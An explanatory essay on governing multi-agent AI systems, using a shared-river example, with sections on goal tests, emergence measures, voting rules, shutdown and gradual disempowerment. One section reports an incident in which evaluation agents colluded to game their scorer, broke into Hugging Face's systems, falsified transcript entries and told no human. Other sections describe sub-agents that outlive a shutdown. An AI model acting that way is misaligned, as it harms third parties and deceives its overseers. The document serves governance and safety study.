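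The result depends on where the tester draws the system's boundary. If a heater started to cool the room, a thermostat that was already built wouldn't adapt, so it fails the test. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and its design process pass together. Most programs trained by reinforcement learning are in the same position, because their behaviour is fixed after training. A language-model agent can read about a change and adjust, but on the river, owners may do much of the adapting by rewriting their agents' instructions after a bad season.

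*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the method because the same system can pass or fail depending on how the tester draws its causal diagram. It also calls the algorithm theoretical rather than practical. The full algorithm needs control over every variable, but a tester can investigate its central question by making a few well-chosen changes.

The algorithm merges agents that share a goal, which is a more serious problem for groups. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a human and a robot with the same goal, it assigned all the decisions to a single agent. It therefore can't distinguish a group agent from three separate agents that each want to save the wetland. The distinction matters when repairing the system. Retraining the three agents would remove an aim that each of them holds, but if the aim comes from the signals between them, the retrained agents may pick it up again.

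### Three changes to the river

Suppose the river carries 50 units a day and the agents always take 20 and leave 30. At least four explanations fit. The agents may be keeping the wetland wet, keeping 30 units in the river for its own sake, keeping the gauge at 30, or following fixed quotas that happen to add up to 20. These explanations predict different total withdrawals when conditions change, provided the agents know about each change and their owners want more water whenever the aim allows it.

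| Change | Wetland | River flow | Gauge reading | Fixed quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The river's supply falls to 44 units | 14 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| The gauge starts to read 5 units too high | 20 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Another stream now feeds the wetland | More than 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The changes happen one at a time, and each starts from the normal 50 units. If the agents take 14, then 25, then 20, they are serving the gauge. In that case the second test leaves only 25 units in the river, so the members should run it in a simulation before trying it on a real wetland. The third change works like handing out cheese at random because it breaks the link between the river and the wetland. Agents that cared about the river only for the wetland's sake will then start to take more.

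The members also need to know whether the aim belongs to the group. They could repeat the tests with a different agent switched off each time. If the remaining two still adjust no matter which agent is off, the aim doesn't depend on any one member. If the adjustment disappears only when the trust's agent is off, the aim is probably the trust's.

The members can use the table to choose only among aims that somebody thought to include. Agents that recognise a test may behave differently during it, so the members should compare the results with what happens in real droughts and gauge failures.

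### Information that only the group has

Instead of intervening, a tester can look for patterns in the group's behaviour that no member's behaviour reveals. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses a method that splits what two agents' present actions reveal about their future into four parts:

total = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundant + synergistic

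Redundant information is available from either agent alone, and synergistic information only from both together. Suppose the river has two equally common kinds of day. On one kind, exactly one of the city and the farms pumps in any given hour. On the other, both pump or neither does. If each agent's own pumping looks random, watching only one of them reveals nothing about the kind of day. Watching both for an hour shows which kind of day it is, so the pair carries one bit of synergistic information.

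A second measure applies to groups of any size. If V is some quantity that describes the whole group and X₁ to Xₙ are the members' actions, the score is

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)]

where I is mutual information, as before. If V is the kind of day, S is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 within a day. If the city and the farms instead both pump all day or both stay off all day, and V is whether they are pumping, each agent alone reveals everything and S is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive score suggests that the whole has some structure of its own. A negative score doesn't rule this out, because the formula subtracts duplicated information more than once.

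Riedl tried these measures on a guessing game. Ten agents each chose a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. They couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know how many agents were playing. After each round, they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If everyone reacts to "too high" in the same way, the next sum is likely to be too low, so the agents have to develop different roles. Riedl checked whether the patterns were due to chance by comparing the results with versions of the data that swapped the agents' identities or shifted their actions in time.

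Groups with only the basic instructions showed strong synergy over time but little coordination towards the target. Giving each agent a personality produced stable differences between them. Those differences complemented each other in ways that served the goal only when the agents were also told to think about what the others might do. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), the combination of synergy and redundancy predicted success in this experiment (p = 0.014), but neither did alone.

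The groups with basic instructions had structure as a whole but no effective common purpose, so these measures can suggest that there is a whole to investigate but can't identify its aim. Someone also has to choose V before using them. Riedl could use the distance from the target because he had set the task. If the river's members chose the water level as V, S might be positive just because wet weeks tend to follow wet weeks, so V should depend only on what the agents do.

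### Signs of a patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for patchwork AGI by monitoring what networks of agents can do. The main sign would be a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of work to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best coalitions can complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They also suggest looking for groups of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information and could become lasting "intelligence cores". Since there may be no clear threshold, they also recommend watching the trend.

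These are signs of capability, and a very capable network might have no aim of its own. A dense cluster of messages might only reflect two firms that trade a lot. A fair test of what a member can do alone should give it as much computing power as the whole group has, because otherwise the group may succeed only by using more. The practical obstacle is that nobody sees all the traffic in a network with many owners. Even so, a cluster that lasts while its members come and go would be a good place to start the more intrusive tests.

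### How a group's aims drift

A test result can go out of date even if nobody changes an agent. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues reported that groups of language-model agents can develop shared conventions without anyone organising them. In a word-matching game like the one described earlier, one name gradually became standard across the group. A minority that always used a different name could then overturn the convention. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues found a similar effect in people, with a tipping point at about 25% of the group.

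The curve that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to their agents makes it possible to estimate such a tipping point. Let s be the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of ordinary ones. If the stubborn agents all support B, and ordinary agents count them like anyone else, A's lead among the ordinary agents settles where

m = tanh[β((m − s)/(1 + s) + h)]

For β = 2 and h = 0.2, the values used earlier, the state in which most ordinary agents support A disappears once s reaches about 0.4, so 20 stubborn agents could tip a group of 50. If they then left, the group would stay with B, because its bias is too weak to return it to A. In the study's simulations, such predictions were close to the observed tipping points across models and opinions.

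De Marzo and colleagues also gradually raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents. With the same members and the same number of stubborn agents, a group could hold either opinion, depending on which side the earlier pressure had come from, even though none of the agents remembered it. An inspector who examined every member of two such groups would find that they differed only in their current opinions, so the groups' history is part of the evidence. The members of a long-lived system should therefore repeat their tests after any large change in who takes part, even if it has since been reversed.

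### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case of agents developing an aim that nobody gave them is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent had its own task and was supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face's systems.

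Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they began looking for a way to trick the program that would score them, which became a joint project. Törnberg describes this as coordination producing shared objectives beyond the assigned tasks. The agents expected the scorer to read their records and reject dishonest solutions, so much of the group's effort went into defeating that check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI hadn't set it up. Nobody could have guessed from the instructions or the scoring program that the group would be working on this.

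METR concluded that the agents broke into a company that stores data mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The outcome alone would have misled investigators, because the break-in looks like an attempt to steal answers. METR's AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't have time to check the tags in detail.

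The agents seem to have kept the project going out of deference to their peers. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result, and METR noticed no free-riding. Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, although one refused to take part and another talked a colleague out of a deceptive email. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

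Nobody ran the tests described above on this group, but some events resembled them. When the agent that had started the main message board was running out of time, it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task, and the work continued, so the group's aim survived the replacement of a leading member. The group also tried new approaches when old ones failed. But activity fell sharply after 12 July, when many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once. The aim may have depended on them, or the remaining agents may have lost interest in the attack because it had revealed little about the scorer.

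The incident also provides weak evidence of the kind a causal test would look for. One prominent agent hoped that the intrusion would give it access to the programs used in its task. It seemed to lose interest after others found no connection, as we would expect if the intrusion was only a means to that end. However, its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have just stopped running. A proper test would rerun the agents with different beliefs about the scorer, but METR couldn't query the main model.

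The signs that Tomašev and colleagues propose appeared earlier. METR judged that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even over a long run. Agents specialised, and one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The main board had been running for more than two days before hundreds of agents turned to the attack. Anyone monitoring the traffic could have spotted the group well before its purpose was clear, and in this case any message between agents was already a warning.

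By Großmann's standard, the agents were misaligned whether or not they did any damage, because the limits of their tasks were fixed in advance and many agents knew they were exceeding them. But this system did have a controller. OpenAI owned every agent, and its formal control failed because it didn't know what the group was doing. Ownership made the investigation easier, because OpenAI could give METR the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, all on a small scale. On the river, an investigator would have to ask three owners for their records, and any of them could refuse.

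## Changing the values, leaving the system and stopping it

Suppose the tests show that the river's agents are managing the gauge reading instead of protecting the wetland, or that they are obeying a limit that is too low. In either case the system has to change, but no one controls it, so no one can simply rewrite it. The members need to agree in advance on how they will revise their rules and aims.

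Even well-chosen rules go wrong over time. The limit of 20% each looked safe until a drought showed that it could kill the wetland. A brewery that later opens upstream won't have agreed to any limit, and the city may double in size. Nobody can be sure how AI agents will respond to a new rule, either. Törnberg therefore takes up the psychologist Donald Campbell's proposal to evaluate reforms as experiments. But rules that are easy to revise can be abused, because whoever holds a majority this year can rewrite them.

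### Three levels of rules

Elinor Ostrom's work distinguishes three levels of rules, which can change at different speeds.

| Level | What it governs | A rule for the river |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Everyday actions | Each member may take 20% of the flow |
| Collective-choice | Who can change the operational rules, and how | The owners set the percentage each spring by majority vote |
| Constitutional | Who can change the collective-choice rules, and who belongs to the group | Admitting a member or changing the voting rule needs a larger majority |

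The levels also help apply Törnberg's principle that people set the goals and agents choose the means. On the river, the agents could swap pumping hours without asking anyone, but only the owners could admit the brewery.

A constitutional rule must be at least as hard to change as the decisions it governs. Suppose admitting a member takes six votes out of seven, but changing that requirement takes only four. Four members can then lower the requirement to four and admit whomever they like.

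### How many votes a change should need

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed how to choose a threshold in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book. Each person expects to lose something from decisions that go against them. This "external cost" falls as more people have to agree, and it reaches zero under unanimity because everyone has a veto. The cost of reaching a decision, however, rises as more people have to agree. If four members out of seven are enough, the others can ignore one who demands too much for its vote, but if all seven have to agree, each can hold out for most of the gain, and many useful deals will never happen. The best threshold minimises the sum of the two costs. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter, they treat the cost of reaching a decision as the only rational economic reason to accept less than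 unanimity.

The best threshold depends on the kind of decision. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity before a group can alter established rights, since losing such a vote could be ruinous. In their example, a zoning board may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it changes the permitted use of a plot. The farms might accept a simple majority to set pumping hours, but not to decide whether they may take water at all.

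Suppose four newcomers have joined the river, which makes seven members, and that each judges proposals independently. Each backs a good change with probability 0.8 and a harmful one with probability 0.2. The chance that at least k members vote yes is

P(at least k) = Σ C(7, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)⁷⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to 7

where p is each member's chance of voting yes and C(7, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of seven.

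| Votes needed | Good changes that pass | Harmful changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 0.47% |
| 6 | 57.7% | 0.04% |
| 7 | 21.0% | 0.001% |

The best row depends on how bad the harmful changes are. Out of a hundred proposals of each kind, requiring five votes rather than four would block about 11.5 more good changes and 2.9 more harmful ones. If the two kinds are equally common, that is worthwhile when a harmful change does more than four times as much harm as a good one does good. Going from five votes to six is worthwhile only when that ratio is above 64, and from six to seven only when it is above 1,024. A bad pumping timetable does little harm and the members can reverse it next month, so four votes should be enough. A decision that could permanently destroy the wetland might need six.

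All of this assumes that the members make mistakes independently. If all seven run the same model and err together, harmful changes pass 20% of the time, whether the rule requires one vote or all seven. If three members run one model and two run each of two others, harmful changes pass 10.4% of the time when four votes are required and 0.8% when six are. When members share a model, having a different model or a person check each proposal can help more than raising the threshold.

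Agents can also submit proposals with almost no effort. If an agent proposes the same harmful change twenty times and the members judge it anew each time, it has about a 49% chance of passing at least once with a threshold of four. With a threshold of six, the chance is about 0.7%. People rarely have the patience for this, but an agent would, so the members should limit how soon a rejected proposal can be resubmitted.

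### Leaving, splitting and merging

A member that keeps losing votes may prefer to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described leaving and complaining as the two ways to respond to an organisation in decline. The possibility of exit can restrain a majority, because the city has a reason to treat the farms decently if they might leave. But if every member can threaten to leave over every decision, each has a veto in practice, and the group has all the hold-out problems of a unanimity rule.

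The withdrawal game shows when the threat is believable. If all three members cooperate, each earns 12 points. Suppose the farms leave, and the city and the trust keep acting together. The pair does best by taking 4 units in total, and so do the farms, so the farms earn 16 points and the other two earn 8 each. But the city and the trust would each earn 9 if they stopped cooperating, because all three members would then take 3 units each. The farms would also earn 9, so if they look ahead, they will stay.

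A group of seven in the same game is more fragile. Each member earns about 5.1 points if they all cooperate. If one leaves, the other six earn about 2.7 each by staying together and only 2.25 by breaking up. The leaver can therefore expect them to stay together, and earns 16. A larger group needs some other way to make leaving unprofitable.

If the farms leave, it seems fair for them to take their own agent, their data and whatever remains of their deposit after fines. The group should hold the deposit until it has checked the meters for the farms' last season, or a member could cheat and leave before anyone noticed. A forecasting program trained on everyone's data is harder to divide, because a copy might reveal the others' private figures. Most importantly, leaving an agreement to limit pumping should not restore the freedom to pump without limit. But terms that are too harsh would trap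 the farms in a bad agreement and remove the pressure that the possibility of leaving puts on the group.

*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* compares this kind of defection to cancer. A cancerous cell stops cooperating with the rest of the organism and treats the body as surroundings to exploit. It does so much damage because it keeps its blood supply. Farms that left the agreement but kept pumping would be in a similar position, while a member that moved to another river would hurt nobody. The comparison is misleading if it implies that every member that leaves is diseased. A body's plan is usually good for the body, but an agreement may be starving the farms, and the preprint says that members may withdraw when a system ignores the stresses they face. It leaves open when members will do so and how rival systems could settle their differences peacefully.

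Splitting a group can duplicate its rights to a shared resource. The original three members could take 60% of the river between them. If they split into two groups and each inherited that right, the groups could together claim 120% of the water. Any limit on a shared resource therefore has to bind the successors jointly, through a treaty or an outside authority. Owners should remain liable for unpaid fines, since otherwise a split would cancel those fines.

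A merger can give one side control of the other. If the seven river members joined a canal group of twelve, the canal members would have a majority of the nineteen votes and could rewrite the river group's rules at the first meeting. The groups could prevent this by requiring separate approval from each side for the merger and for constitutional changes in the first few years. This would also slow the merged group down when the two sides disagreed.

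### Stopping work that has spread

Suppose the farms' agent becomes dangerous and the farms switch it off. By then, it has asked a contractor's agent to open a sluice, booked a pump for three in the morning and passed a login to a forecasting agent. The work goes on because it no longer needs the farms' agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same danger when a supervising agent stops and the sub-agents it launched keep running unseen. Switching an agent off can also start something new. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) discusses a task that begins when the agent stops sending a regular signal, so someone has to disable the task before stopping the agent.

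*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs of a successful shutdown prove little. An acknowledged cancellation may mean only that the service will try to cancel. Revoking one credential can leave others derived from it valid, and jobs that a service has already accepted may still run. The paper's hardest case is a worker with two clients. If the contractor's agent serves both the farms and the city, shutting it down to stop the farms' job would also stop the city's legitimate work.

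Their remedy is to tie every task to the authority that permits it. When the farms' authority ends, nobody can issue new permissions under it, and every service that can cause a real effect blocks requests that rely on it. The system then accounts for every outstanding task, credential and message, including messages in transit between services. The contractor's agent may continue only work that the city's authority alone justifies. The system finally reports "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown", and it never changes "unknown" to "stopped" merely because time has run out.

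In a small staged test without real outside services, a scheduled action still went through in both runs that relied on cancellation and in one run that ended the authority without barriers. With the barriers in place, the action failed, even after a restart. The test covered only a few cases, and the guarantee applies only to services that register and report honestly. On a river with several owners, the answer would stay "unknown" if even one contractor did not report.

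Other proposals try to reduce the dependence on cooperation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a contractual "kill switch" that invalidates every credential along a chain of delegation, whether or not the agents agree. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) would report any agents it could not reach and call in people if the process took longer than a declared limit. Both need a reliable record of who delegated what to whom. *Safe AI Evaluation* would prevent agents from modifying such records, a sensible precaution because some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified entries in their transcripts. It adds that a shutdown may not undo what has already happened outside the system.

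The members also have to decide who may press the button. They could divide a digital key among the seven so that any three can use it together. If each member recognises a real emergency with probability 0.8 and mistakes a normal day for one with probability 0.2, a three-vote rule would stop the system in 99.5% of real emergencies and on 14.8% of normal days. That many false alarms may be tolerable if a stop lasts a few hours. Stopping the system should therefore take fewer votes than changing the rules or keeping the system stopped.

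The power to stop the system can also be used for coercion. Three members could threaten to halt the pumps during the harvest unless the farms gave up part of their share, and a thief with three pieces of the key could threaten everyone in the same way. To limit the damage, stops could expire automatically, and members could be required to publish their reasons and penalized if a stop proved groundless. The members should also define in advance what "stopped" means. If every pump shut down, the city's homes would have no water, so the safe state might be to pump at a low fixed rate that covers drinking water and leaves the rest in the river.

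### Whether people should have the last word

These arrangements share out control but don't settle who decides when they fail. Some writers think such a system should not exist unless people have the final authority over it. Törnberg bases his design on human authority over collective aims. He argues that an experiment can measure whether agents stick to an objective, but not whether the objective is legitimate. He adds that the people in charge must answer to everyone their decisions affect.

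*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for worrying about the loss of human influence. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without them. Wages make up around 60% of US national output and household spending around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who are willing to cooperate. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and the same could happen in a state funded by taxes from AI companies. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, human influence could fade without any AI system trying to seize power. Wealth from automation could then buy political influence, which could in turn speed up automation.

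Competition makes this hard to stop from within. Suppose each of the river's three owners has a person approve large withdrawals. An owner that drops this check gains 2 points from faster trading but creates a risk that takes 1 point from every owner, including itself. Each owner therefore does 1 point better by dropping the check, whatever the others do, but if all three drop it, each ends up 1 point worse off than if all had kept it. The owners could agree to keep the check, but the agreement would have to bind newcomers and be enforceable against anyone who broke it. If nobody can enforce such an agreement, the owners may be unable to fix the problem even if they all see it.

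Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes things worse, but leave out strikes, political movements and changes of attitude that could slow or reverse the process. This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast. The objection is weaker against the mechanism itself, because strikes work only while employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. Jedlička also expects serious social conflict, which would itself be dangerous.

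Arbel and colleagues, who defend the idea of AI-run companies, reply that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. That power is worth less if politicians rely on AI systems to interpret the law and advise on how it should change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence, and treats the loss as permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence. By this standard, the owners' right to amend the river's rules matters only if they can still understand the rules and run the pumps.

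One objection to a final authority is that the humans who hold it may be as unaccountable as the machines. If the city's mayor could overrule everyone on the river, for example, the farms and the trust would have no way to hold the mayor to account. A single authority is also an obvious target for bribes, lobbying and password theft, and its mistakes affect everyone. If agents turned out to have interests of their own, they would have no say under a final authority. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that centralised oversight of large agent networks may not be possible.

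Some of Kulveit and colleagues' arguments support this side too. If governments handed out the wealth that AI produces, they would correct one problem but gain economic power over citizens who no longer pay for the state. Letting governments protect culture from AI would give them more control over what people see and say. The paper argues that human influence is worth protecting, but it gives no reason to trust any one institution to protect it.

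Intermediate proposals keep people in charge without centralising the whole system. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes building markets for agents on decentralised, open-source infrastructure to prevent corporate capture, while keeping critical systems under human jurisdiction with emergency stops. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) want a network of people and AI agents to enforce the rules of a governance graph, as they set out in *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, the theoretical companion to the market experiment described earlier. Many such designs draw on the tradition of polycentric governance, which McGinnis (2020) describes in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* as a system of overlapping authorities that act with some independence under common rules.

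On the river, this could mean giving each of a controller's powers to different people.

| Power | Who holds it | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goals of the whole | The seven owners, by six votes | A court can strike down a goal that harms outsiders, but can't choose another |
| Changing the parts | Each owner, for its own agent | The owners together can suspend an unsafe agent |
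| Stopping the whole | Any three owners, or the regional water authority, for three days | Only five owners can extend the stop |

Checks like these help most if the authorities fail independently. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of capturing any one authority. If a single authority makes the major decisions, the company has a 10% chance of controlling them. If decisions need approval from two of three independent authorities, the chance falls to 2.8%. But if all three take advice from the same AI supplier, one failure could compromise them all and the chance could return to 10%. McGinnis's guide makes a related point about governments, that the independence of formally separate bodies has to be checked case by case.

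Divided authority is also risky, because the bodies may block each other while the wetland dries out. A default can reduce this risk. For example, if the owners and the court disagree during a drought, the stricter limit could apply until they settle the matter.

Kulveit and colleagues raise a deeper doubt about checks and balances. Companies, states and individuals can all gain from handing work to AI, so the institutions that are supposed to restrain each other may all hand over more of it. They conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. A modest requirement for the river would be that at least one body with the power to stop the system gains nothing from faster automation and can use that power without help from the agents it is stopping.
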